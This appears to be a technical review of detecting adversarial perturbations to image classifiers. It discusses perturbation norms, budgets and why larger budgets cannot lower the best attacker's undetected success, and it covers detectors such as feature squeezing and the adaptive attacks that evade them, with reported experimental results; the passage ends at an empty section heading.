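# Detecting adversarial perturbations at inference time, and what a limit on their size changes

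## Perturbation size, bounds and detectors

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Researchers have studied the problem most in image recognition. An attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes its pixel values slightly, so that the network labels it as something else but a person would still describe it the same way. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the most famous case, in which a network that correctly labelled a photograph "panda" labelled it "gibbon", with high confidence, after a faint pattern was added. The adversarial perturbation is the difference between the original input and the attacker's version.

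One response is to build a classifier that answers correctly on adversarially perturbed inputs. This has proved very difficult, and many researchers have turned to detection, which looks easier. A detector flags a suspicious input at inference time, when it reaches a model already in use, so that the system can refuse to answer.

Nearly all of this work assumes that the attacker can change the input only by a limited amount. Some attacks have no such limit, including several that use one neural network to produce inputs that fool another. These attacks might be easier to detect, since a bigger change should leave bigger traces, but that depends on how size is measured and on how much the attacker knows about the detector.

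### Measuring a perturbation

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the format of the standard test set CIFAR-10, holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Let the values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), write x for the original and x′ for the attacked version, and let δ = x′ − x be the perturbation. Two norms, or measures of size, dominate the literature:

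- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, the biggest change to any single value.

Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so a change of 8/255 shifts a value by eight levels. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values by that amount, the L∞ size is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the L2 size is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

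Suppose instead that the attacker changes only one pixel, from black to white. Three values change by 1 each, so the L2 size is √3 ≈ 1.73, almost the same as before, but the L∞ size is now 1, about 32 times larger. In general, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞ for an image with n values, so the two sizes can differ by a factor of up to √n, which grows with resolution. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of 8/255 everywhere has an L2 size of about 12.2. A perturbation's size therefore means little without the norm and the image format.

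The budget ε is the largest perturbation, measured in a stated norm, that an attacker may use. The permitted inputs around an original input x form the set B_ε(x), which contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Attacks limit the size of a perturbation in different ways. The basic iterative method, one of the attacks that Wiyatno and colleagues survey, changes the image in small steps and, after each step, brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back within that limit. This is a hard bound because no output can exceed it. The older L-BFGS attack uses a soft bound. It looks for the x′ that minimises c‖δ‖₂ plus a term that shrinks as the model's output approaches the attacker's chosen wrong label. The weight c sets how strongly size is penalised, but no size is forbidden. AdvGAN, which trains a network to output perturbations, also penalises size in this way.

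An unrestricted adversarial example is an input that the model misclassifies but humans label correctly, with no norm limit on its distance from any original input. The attacker may even have generated it from scratch, in which case there is no original x and so no perturbation to measure.

### Why researchers adopted a bound

An attacker without any constraint can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, which the model will then correctly classify as a dog. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give this as the reason for bounding the size of a perturbation. Their definition assumes that small changes do not alter the true class, so any change in the model's answer must be a mistake. The bound is a proxy for the true label staying the same. It also makes a defence's claim precise enough to refute.

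The budget at which the assumption fails depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues point out that with an L∞ budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess. In CIFAR-10, noise of L∞ size 0.2 is already enough to make most of the small images unrecognisable, whereas handwritten digits often stay legible at 0.3. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (about 0.03) is well below all of these.

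A looser justification for the limit is that nobody should notice the change, but the norm is a worse substitute for this requirement. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any of the usual norms. Images at the same L2 distance from an original can also range from nearly identical to obviously damaged. Even a perturbation within the customary limit may be noticeable. In Redgrave and Czajka's *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people asked to spot altered images almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed stronger ones with some consistency.

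It is also unclear whether real attackers care about keeping perturbations small. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a compelling example of a practical attack that requires the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and did not find one. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter must preserve the content, but can crop or re-film the picture openly because the viewers also want the stream to get through. Other attackers need only an input that arouses no suspicion, and some, such as a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone, face no constraint on the input at all.

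The norm bound is still useful because, as Carlini and colleagues argue, a model that fails even against small perturbations will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings, though one that withstands them may still fail against other attacks. But the bound excludes a great many inputs that keep their label, and an attacker who ignores it can use any of them.

### Detectors, their errors and their opponents

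A detector lets a classifier reject an input instead of labelling it. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, writes the combination as a function that returns either an ordinary label or ⊥, for "rejected". Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and reject those that score above a threshold.

The detection threshold is usually set from clean data. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) score n clean inputs, choose an acceptable false-positive rate α, and use the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 999 clean inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th score, and about one clean input in twenty will score above it. The procedure needs no adversarial examples, so it can't guarantee how many of them the detector will catch.

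A detector's true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. Lowering the detection threshold raises both. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested one early family of detectors on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and found that catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images, which few users would tolerate. Even a 5% false-positive rate can be a problem where attacks are rare. If ten inputs in 10,000 are adversarial, the detector raises about 500 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

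Papers often summarize the trade-off with the AUROC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Both the true-positive rate and the AUROC depend on the attacker. An oblivious attacker ignores the detector and tries only to fool the classifier, while an adaptive attacker knows the detector and optimises against it as well. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this difference matters because an attacker who commits to a procedure first produces a fixed population of inputs, so a defender can collect samples and learn what sets them apart. An attacker who moves second, knowing the detector, produces inputs that depend on it, which leaves no fixed population to learn. Carlini and colleagues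 accordingly treat success against an oblivious attacker as a bare minimum that does not show how a detector will perform against later attacks.

Researchers now mostly test detectors against attacks designed to evade them. *GraphRectify* (2026), on moving a detector from one network to another, uses only such attacks in its final evaluation. Each tries to cause a misclassification and evade the detector at once, within an L∞ bound of 8/255. *Learning to Verify* (2026) shows how much these attacks can weaken a detector. Its detector uses a threshold calibrated to a 5% false-positive rate. Even when its training included attacks aimed at the detector, 53.80% of such attacks got past it. Without that training, 99.80% did, and the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.01. An AUROC of 0.01 means that the detector almost always scored an attacked input as less suspicious than a clean one.

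A defender needs to know an attack's undetected success, the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector fails to flag. Attack success counts only the misclassifications. An attack that fools the classifier every time but is flagged 95% of the time has an undetected success of 5%. An attack that fools the classifier on 60% of inputs, half of which the detector then flags, has an undetected success of 30%. The second attack does more harm despite its lower attack success, and neither attack success nor the detection rate is enough on its own to establish this.

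### Three meanings of "magnitude"

Writers on detection use "magnitude" for several quantities that can differ widely within one experiment.

Perturbation size is the norm of the perturbation δ in a single attacked input. The budget is the largest size we assume the attacker may use. The certified radius describes the defence and is the distance within which a property has been proved for every possible perturbation. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) offers this sort of guarantee for L2 perturbations. Its detector provably rejects every adversarial example within the budget, but rejects some clean inputs as a result. The detector may still work beyond the certified radius, but the proof does not cover perturbations that large.

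An attack's budget limits how large a perturbation may be but doesn't determine its actual size, and confusing budget with size causes trouble. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates attacks that search for any error within a budget from attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. An attack of the second type may be unbounded, meaning it has no budget, yet it produces very small perturbations because it minimizes their size. An attack of the first type with a budget of 8/255 will commonly use all of it, because its objective doesn't reward a smaller perturbation. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the distortion that an unbounded attack needed, since its success rate should always be 100%.

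### What a larger budget can do

Take a fixed classifier f and a fixed detector D, with D(x′) = 1 when the detector flags x′. For an input x with true label y, the best attacker succeeds at budget ε if B_ε(x) contains at least one x′ that f misclassifies and D leaves unflagged. Averaged over inputs, the best possible undetected success is

U(ε) = E [ max over x′ in B_ε(x) of 1{ f(x′) ≠ y and D(x′) = 0 } ],

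where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Now raise the budget from ε to some larger ε′. Every x′ in B_ε(x) also lies in B_ε′(x), because a perturbation no larger than ε is no larger than ε′. A maximum over a set cannot fall when the set gains members. So U(ε) ≤ U(ε′): undetected success stays level or rises. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 who finds that large changes trip the detector can go back to submitting small ones.

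*CivicBench* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated political video, applies the same reasoning from the defender's side. It counts a generated clip as caught under attack only if the detector flags every clip within ε of it. A larger ε adds clips to that test and removes none, so the true-positive rate can only stay the same or fall. The false-positive rate on unattacked inputs does not change, because ε does not affect them.

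The argument requires only that one set of permitted inputs contain the other, so it also applies when the two sets are defined by different norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, every perturbation with L∞ size up to 8/255 has an L2 size of at most 1.74, so an attacker limited to an L2 size of 1.74 is at least as strong as one limited to an L∞ size of 8/255. The argument also holds if the input must keep its true label for humans, because removing the inputs that break this rule from both sets leaves the smaller set inside the larger.

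This requires the classifier and detector to stay the same. A defender who retrains for each budget or moves the threshold is comparing different systems, and U may rise or fall. The claim also assumes the best attacker, who finds a successful input whenever one exists. Real attacks search imperfectly, and Gilmer and colleagues note that computing robustness exactly under norm bounds is intractable in general. They use the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a defence seems to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker, and take it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete. Carlini and colleagues use the same idea as a routine check. If attack success drops as the permitted distortion grows, the attack probably has a flaw. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends plotting results over a range of budgets instead of reporting a single success rate, which makes such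 a drop easy to see.

"Unbounded perturbations are easier to detect" can therefore be true of a particular attack. It cannot be true of the best attacker.

Measurements against oblivious attackers often show detection improving with the perturbation budget. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) test whether a batch of inputs contains adversarial examples while holding the false-alarm rate fixed. Against standard attacks, their method is close to perfect at larger budgets, and a batch of ten images is enough at ε = 4/255, but the method weakens as the budget shrinks. The pattern does not always hold. Yun and colleagues combine two scores, and against attacks that did not try to evade either, one generally improved as ε grew while the other often got worse.

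Against an adaptive attacker, the trend can reverse, with detection becoming harder as the perturbation budget grows. In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy (2026) built a detector for fraudulent accounts in transaction and social networks, then attacked it with full access to its gradients, which an optimiser can use to lower the detector's score. AUROC fell steadily from 0.90 at ε = 0.01 to 0.66 at ε = 0.5. This is one attack on one detector, and its budgets apply to account features, so they are not comparable with pixel budgets. Still, one would expect this pattern from an attacker who uses the larger budget well.

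## Early detectors and attacks that used larger perturbations

Detection can become harder as perturbations grow, even if the attack doesn't use the detector. The clearest evidence comes from detectors proposed in 2016 and 2017. At the time, hardly anyone tested a detector against an attacker who knew about it, and high detection rates were common.

### Ten detectors and the distortion needed to evade them

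Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers. They used images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Without a detector, their classifiers labelled 91.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 99.4% of clean MNIST images correctly.

Besides an oblivious and an adaptive attacker, they considered a third with limited knowledge. This attacker knew what type of detector the defender used and how the defender had trained it, but had neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

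None of the three had a limit on perturbation size. Their attack searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that gives a chosen wrong label a higher score than every other label, by at least a margin κ. When κ is zero, the classifier only just picks the wrong label. A larger κ requires the classifier to be more confident in the wrong label, which takes a larger perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner therefore compared the mean L2 size of successful perturbations with and without the detector, rather than success rates. This measures a detector's value by how much extra distortion it forces the attacker to use.

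Most of the ten detectors forced adaptive attackers to enlarge their perturbations very little. The detector of Grosse and colleagues adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and retrains the network on clean and attacked images together. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of oblivious attacks and correctly labeled half of the rest, so fewer than 1% succeeded undetected. But the network gives each image only one label, so an adaptive attacker who makes it output a wrong digit also evades the detector. This attack succeeded every time, and on MNIST the mean L2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, where the detector already flagged far too many clean images, the increase was under 5%.

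The limited-knowledge attacker trained a separate copy of the defended network on different data, attacked the copy, and submitted the results to the real network. This worked 98% of the time at a mean L2 size of 5.3. The same attack on a network with no detector needed 5.1. The detector therefore added only 0.2 to the distortion the attacker needed, far less than not having the network's parameters did.

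The table gives the price of evasion for an adaptive attacker, as Carlini and Wagner measured it for six of the ten detectors.

| Detector | Data | Mean L2 without detector | Mean L2 with detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate clean-or-attacked classifier (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Network that reads inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
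| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Disagreement under random dropout (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Disagreement under random dropout (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about fivefold |
| Blurring before classification (Li) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.05 | none |

The similarity detector worked well on MNIST but was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of attacked images looked more typical of their new class than the unaltered images did of their original class.

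The dropout detector resisted attacks best. It switches off random parts of the network, runs the same image many times, and flags the image if the predictions vary too much. It caught 75% of oblivious attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, and it still caught 60% of the images from the first adaptive attack. A second attack, aimed at many random versions of the network at once, succeeded 98% of the time, but fooling many networks takes a larger perturbation than fooling one. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken. They also call its distortion of 3.68 the largest that any of the detectors required, although they report 3.81 for the similarity detector. At about this size, the changes to MNIST digits start to become noticeable, while the CIFAR-10 images still looked unaltered. Both judgements are based on looking at the pictures, without a test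 on human subjects.

An oblivious attacker, who doesn't know about a defence, can sometimes make up for that with a larger perturbation, as the blurring result shows. This defence replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it before the image reaches the classifier. Blurring undid 80% of oblivious attacks that aimed for the smallest possible perturbation. An oblivious attacker could still succeed by aiming for a higher-margin misclassification, which took about three times the distortion. An adaptive attacker, who treated the blur as another layer of the network and attacked the combined network, needed no extra distortion.

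These average perturbation sizes also indicate when a size limit would make a detector useful. If every MNIST image needed exactly the average perturbation, 2.05 to fool the classifier alone and 2.26 to fool Grosse's detector as well, the detector would help only if the limit fell between those values. With a lower limit, an attacker could not fool the classifier anyway, and with a higher one, an attacker could fool both. For dropout on MNIST, the range would be much wider, from 2.05 to 3.68. Real images vary around these averages, so the range would not have exact boundaries, but an attacker without a limit could fool both the classifier and the detector in every case.

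### Feature squeezing

The detector that best shows the effect of larger perturbations, which was not among the ten, comes from *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017). It builds on their observation that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the surplus. The detector makes a simplified, or "squeezed", copy of each input and runs the classifier on both versions. The two predictions should nearly agree on a clean image, so the detector flags the input if they differ a lot.

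They simplified images in two ways. The first reduces the number of levels a pixel can take, which removes small changes spread over many pixels. In the extreme case, it turns a greyscale digit into pure black and white. The second smooths the image, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes large changes to a few isolated pixels.

A classifier outputs a probability for each label, and the suspicion score is the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities for the original image and for the squeezed copy. The score ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different label for each. Suppose the classifier gives an image a 95% chance of being a dog and 5% of being a cat, and gives the squeezed copy 10% and 90%. The score is |0.95 − 0.10| + |0.05 − 0.90| = 1.70. With several squeezers,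 the detector uses the highest of their scores.

Xu and colleagues used clean images to set the threshold, allowing a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The threshold was 1.14 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.0029 on MNIST, because squeezing a clean digit hardly changes the prediction. On other images, the detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, with a false-positive rate of 4%, and 85% on CIFAR-10, with a rate of 5%. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

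*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), a short note on minimum-size attacks, remarks that these attacks are effective partly because they change the input as little as possible, and that this is also why squeezing works so well against them.

The detector did much worse against two older, cruder attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, and the basic iterative method takes many smaller steps. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 21% of the first and 55% of the second, compared with 98% or more of the minimum-size attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected that the cruder attacks escaped detection because their perturbations were larger.

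Their measurements only partly support this. The single-step attack, with a mean L2 size of 0.86, was larger than the L2 and L∞ versions of the minimum-size attack. But the iterative attack averaged only 0.37 in L2 and 0.008 in L∞. The L∞ version of the minimum-size attack, aimed at the next class in order, was larger on both measures, at 0.45 and 0.012, and the detector caught 98% of it. Attacks that completely rewrote a few pixels had L2 sizes between 2.1 and 5.5, and the detector still caught 84% to 100% of them, since median smoothing erases isolated pixels. The L2 size of a perturbation therefore does not determine whether squeezing will expose it, and extra size helps an attack only if it helps the wrong label survive the squeezing.

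### The same attack with a larger margin

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used larger perturbations in this way. They reused the original work's classifiers and thresholds, drew 100 random test images from each dataset, and reran the minimum-size L2 attack. They changed only the required margin κ, which the original experiments had set to 10. The table shows their results for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success.

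| Data | Required margin κ | Mean L2 size | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.96 | 0% |
| MNIST | 20 | 2.47 | 15% |
| MNIST | 30 | 3.02 | 64% |
| MNIST | 40 | 3.59 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.27 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.71 | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1.42 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 2.83 | 100% |

With 100 images, a figure such as 87% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, which is small compared with a rise from 0%.

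For this attack on this detector, larger perturbations were harder to detect, even though the attack did not optimise against the detector. Its objective included only the classifier and the size of the perturbation, as in the attacks that squeezing had caught. The attackers were not wholly oblivious to the detector, since they had to notice that a larger margin helps and decide how far to raise it, but this takes a few trials and no access to the detector's workings.

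On MNIST, the way an attack distributed its distortion also mattered. Sharma and Chen tried a variant that penalises the sum of the absolute changes as well as the L2 size, which favours concentrating the perturbation in fewer pixels. It reached 80% undetected success at a mean L2 size of 2.77, compared with 64% at 3.02 for the plain attack. The variant had no such advantage on CIFAR-10, where both attacks reached 78% at κ = 30 and the plain attack had the smaller L2 size.

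Forcing one particular wrong label took larger perturbations. When the target was the label that the classifier considered least likely, attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded undetected only 6% of the time at κ = 30, and reaching 94% required a mean L2 size of 2.13.

### Why the extra size helps

The mechanism appears even in a classifier with a straight boundary between two labels. If the detector flags any input within 0.5 of the boundary on either side, a clean input at a distance of 1.0 passes.

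An attacker now pushes the input straight towards the boundary. A push of 1.2 moves it 0.2 past the boundary, so the classifier makes a mistake but the detector flags the input. A push of 1.6 moves it 0.6 past the boundary, and the detector misses it. The larger perturbation is harder to detect because the detector can't measure perturbations without the original input, so it relies only on where the submitted input lies.

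The required margin, κ, controls how far past the boundary the attack goes. For a straight boundary, the wrong label's lead over the right one is g(x) = w · x + b, where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. The boundary is where g(x) = 0, and an input x lies at a distance of |g(x)| / ‖w‖₂ from it. To obtain a lead of κ, the attacker must therefore land κ / ‖w‖₂ past the boundary. If ‖w‖₂ = 10 and the original input is at a distance of 1 from the boundary, the attack needs a perturbation of size 1.2 for κ = 2 and 1.6 for κ = 6. Raising κ increases the perturbation and also moves the input out of the zone that the detector flags.

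Feature squeezing has an effect similar to measuring an input's distance from the decision boundary, though it doesn't compute that distance. It changes the input slightly, which can move an input that is barely past the boundary back across it and change the label. The black-and-white squeezer, for example, rounds every pixel value below 0.5 to 0 and every value above 0.5 to 1. If an attacker raises a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, squeezing rounds it to 0 and removes the change, but if the attacker raises it to 0.6, squeezing rounds it to 1 and makes the change larger.

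In the straight-boundary example, the detector helps against an attacker with a limited budget. The attacker needs a perturbation of just over 1.0 without the detector and just over 1.5 with it, so a budget of 1.2 is enough to fool the classifier but not to escape detection. An attacker with no limit always succeeds. The defender cannot widen the flagged zone indefinitely, because at a width of 1.0 it would include the clean input. Tramèr later generalized this constraint and used it to compare the claims made for 14 detectors with what classifiers achieve.

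However, pushing an input further past the boundary can make it easier to detect. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that most standard attacks produce inputs that are unusual in one of two ways. Attacks that minimise the size of the perturbation land abnormally close to the boundary, and attacks that maximise the classifier's error land where its confidence is abnormally high. Suppose a detector looks for both by flagging inputs less than 0.5 or more than 2.0 from the boundary. The push of 1.6 still goes undetected, but a push of 3.5 lands 2.5 past the boundary and is flagged. An attacker who knows the detector would aim for the range it doesn't flag, and a larger budget still allows that.

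### Does success without a limit count?

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already attacked an early version of feature squeezing with an adaptive search for images that fool the classifier and keep the suspicion score low. They succeeded on every image. Their perturbations had a mean L2 size of 4.76 on MNIST, compared with 1.38 for a classifier without squeezing, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.21. Their CIFAR-10 images had a lower average suspicion score than the clean originals, 0.168 against 0.225.

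Xu and colleagues replied that these success rates are not a useful measure of robustness, because the attacker could change any pixel by any amount. An attacker with no limit on distortion can always make a classifier err, but often only with an image that people cannot recognise or would immediately suspect.

They supported this with an experiment on MNIST. Their revised detector used a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundred times stricter than the one He and colleagues had faced. The adaptive attack succeeded against it on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success. When they clipped the perturbations to an L∞ size of 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1%.

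The reply rests on a sound principle, which is why researchers adopted a bound, and some of the later results are open to the same objection. Sharma and Chen also tested the basic iterative method, an iterative fast-gradient attack, and raised its L∞ bound until success stopped improving. On MNIST, the attack reached 100% undetected success only at an L∞ size of 0.9, enough to turn a black pixel almost white, and they acknowledge that the digits were clearly distorted. On CIFAR-10, it reached 100% at 0.07, where they describe the distortion as minimal. They support that description with sample images but did not test it with human viewers.

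The clipping experiment is much weaker than the principle. The perturbations in the successful adaptive images had an average L∞ size of 0.79, so clipping them to 0.3 removed much of what made them work. An attacker bound by the limit would search within it from the start, and Xu and colleagues did not run that attack. The low success rate shows that most of these images fail after clipping, but it doesn't show whether other images within the limit would have succeeded.

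If perturbations with an L∞ size above 0.3 are excluded when they evade the detector, they should also be excluded from the detector's original results. Six of the ten MNIST attacks behind its 98% detection rate had average L∞ sizes between 0.66 and 1.0.

The adaptive attack was also weaker than it could have been. It succeeded on 68% of MNIST images at a mean L2 size of 2.80, while Sharma and Chen's attack reached 87% at 3.59 without taking the detector into account. One likely reason is that reducing a pixel to black or white gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. Because of this, He and colleagues left that squeezer out of the search and only checked afterwards whether an image passed it. Sharma and Chen's attack relied on a larger margin, which did not require a gradient through the squeezer.

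The reply is weakest on CIFAR-10, where Xu and colleagues did not test the adaptive attack. Sharma and Chen reached their 96% with perturbations whose mean L2 size was 1.42, less than the 1.74 produced by shifting every value in the image by 8/255. But the same perturbations average 0.13 in L∞, about four times the customary limit of 8/255. Even the iterative attack's 0.07 is more than twice that limit, and Sharma and Chen do not report its success at smaller bounds. Their results therefore refute the claim that feature squeezing detects this family of attacks in general, but they do not show how it would perform against the best attack within an L∞ limit of 8/255.

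Xu and colleagues also proposed choosing the black-and-white cutoff at random so that the attacker could not plan for it. With no limit on perturbation size, this lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three different cutoffs at once brought the rate back up to about 47%, and the mean L2 size of the successful perturbations rose from 2.80 to 3.63. As with dropout, randomness made evasion harder, but an attacker with no size limit could partly overcome it by using larger perturbations.

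Later researchers evaded detectors while keeping perturbations within a fixed limit. Tramèr and colleagues reduced one detector's detection rate from a claimed 71.4% to 0% within an L∞ limit of 8/255, although another detector kept part of its robustness. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) defeated four more detectors, raising the reported attack success against one of them from 2% to 100% at the same limit. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade of proposed defences that adaptive attacks later broke, and concludes that none yet satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

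## Detectors that read pixel statistics or internal activations

Feature squeezing relies on how a classifier's predictions change, so an attacker could defeat it by making the classifier more confident in the wrong label. Some other detectors measure the image without using the classifier, while others record the network's internal activations, the values its layers compute on the way to a prediction. Some of these detectors catch larger perturbations more often than smaller ones, at least against attacks that aren't designed to evade them.

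### Measuring fine detail

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, measures how much of an image consists of sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. In an ordinary photograph, these occur mostly at the edges of objects, with smooth areas in between. The standard L∞ attacks push nearly every pixel up or down with little regard to its neighbours, which adds sharp changes everywhere. The detector computes

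T(x) = (Gu)ᵀP(Gu) / Σ xᵢⱼ².

Here u is the greyscale image with a border one pixel wide copied from its edges, G is a matrix that estimates the slope of the brightness at each point, and P is a diagonal matrix of positive weights. The numerator is therefore a weighted sum of squared slopes, called the gradient energy. The denominator is the sum of the squared pixel values, so multiplying the whole image by a constant leaves T unchanged. G and P come from a family of numerical methods called mimetic operators, which give the detector its name. The defender sets a threshold for T using clean images, and needs no adversarial examples or access to the classifier.

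T depends on how a perturbation is arranged as well as on its size. Suppose one perturbation adds 16/255 to every pixel of a grey image, and another alternately adds and subtracts 16/255 in a chessboard pattern. They have the same L∞ and L2 sizes. The first leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged, while the second changes each difference by 32/255, so only the second raises T.

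Corbino tested the detector on one photograph of peppers, 227 pixels square, which SqueezeNet, a small network, labelled "bell pepper" with 41% confidence. The two attacks were the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of the basic iterative method. Both had an L∞ budget of 16/255, and each PGD step was 2/255. The control was a smooth wave of light and dark whose peak height was also 16/255. Corbino computed the slope estimates at four orders, from 2 to 8, with higher orders using more of the surrounding pixels.

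| Input | Network's label | T relative to the clean image, order 2 | Order 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | doormat | 4.09 | 5.05 |
| PGD | maraca | 1.94 | 2.23 |
| Smooth wave | not an attack | within 1% | within 1% |

PGD is the stronger attack, since it brought the network to nearly 100% confidence in the wrong label, but by Corbino's figures it raised T only about 30% as much as FGSM did. The two perturbations have the same L∞ size. FGSM computes the classifier's gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full 16/255, while PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step, so some values reverse direction and finish short of the limit. Corbino attributes the smaller rise in T to PGD's more economical perturbation, but he does not report its L2 size. PGD would also raise T less if it more often moved neighbouring pixels in the same direction.

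For a given high-frequency pattern, a larger perturbation is easier to detect. Gradient energy grows with the square of a pattern's height, so halving the FGSM pattern should cut its contribution to about a quarter. At order 2, T would be roughly 1.8 times its clean value at 8/255 and 1.2 times at 4/255. This estimate ignores clipping and assumes the pattern is unrelated to the edges in the original image.

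Estimating a true-positive or false-positive rate takes more than one photograph. A picture of gravel contains far more fine detail than a picture of peppers, and the detection threshold has to be higher than the value of T for nearly all clean images. If T commonly varies by a factor of two or more between clean photographs, the detector would often miss the doubling that PGD caused.

Corbino also concedes that an attacker who minimises T while causing a misclassification could bring T close to its clean value, but would succeed less often or need a larger L∞ budget. He calls the gap between FGSM and PGD a mild preview of this, though he did not run such an attack. An attacker with no size limit can use the larger perturbation, so removing the limit may make this detector easier to evade.

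### A known pattern in Gaussian noise

A simple model shows when size alone determines detection. Let each value of a clean input be independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let the attacker always add the same pattern s. A defender who knows s can compute

t = (s · x) / (σ‖s‖₂),

which measures how strongly the input x resembles the pattern. On clean inputs, t follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On attacked inputs the mean rises to d = ‖s‖₂ / σ, the pattern's L2 size divided by the noise level, and the spread stays the same. Flagging every input with t above 1.645 gives a false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of

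1 − Φ(1.645 − d),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no other detector with the same false-positive rate catches more of these attacks.

| Pattern size relative to noise, d | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 99% |

The claim that unbounded perturbations are easier to detect rests on this intuition, which assumes that the pattern is fixed and that the defender knows it. If the attacker switches to another pattern while the defender still tests for s, only the part of the new pattern that lies along s affects t. A perturbation with d = 3 whose component along s is a third of its length is flagged 26% of the time, as if d were 1. One at right angles to s is flagged 5% of the time, the same rate as a clean input, however large it is. A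 CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which leaves 3,071 independent directions at right angles to s, though not all of them will be useful because the attacker still has to fool the classifier.

A defender who knows nothing about the pattern can still detect a large enough perturbation by adding up the squared values of the input and flagging unusually large totals. With 3,072 values and the same 5% false-positive rate, this method catches half of the attacks when d is about 11, roughly seven times the 1.6 needed when the pattern is known.

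Corbino's detector falls between these cases because it assumes that the pattern is fine detail spread over the whole image, but not which exact pattern it is. The smooth wave hardly affected it for the same reason that a perturbation at right angles to s would not affect t.

### How detection changes as perturbations grow

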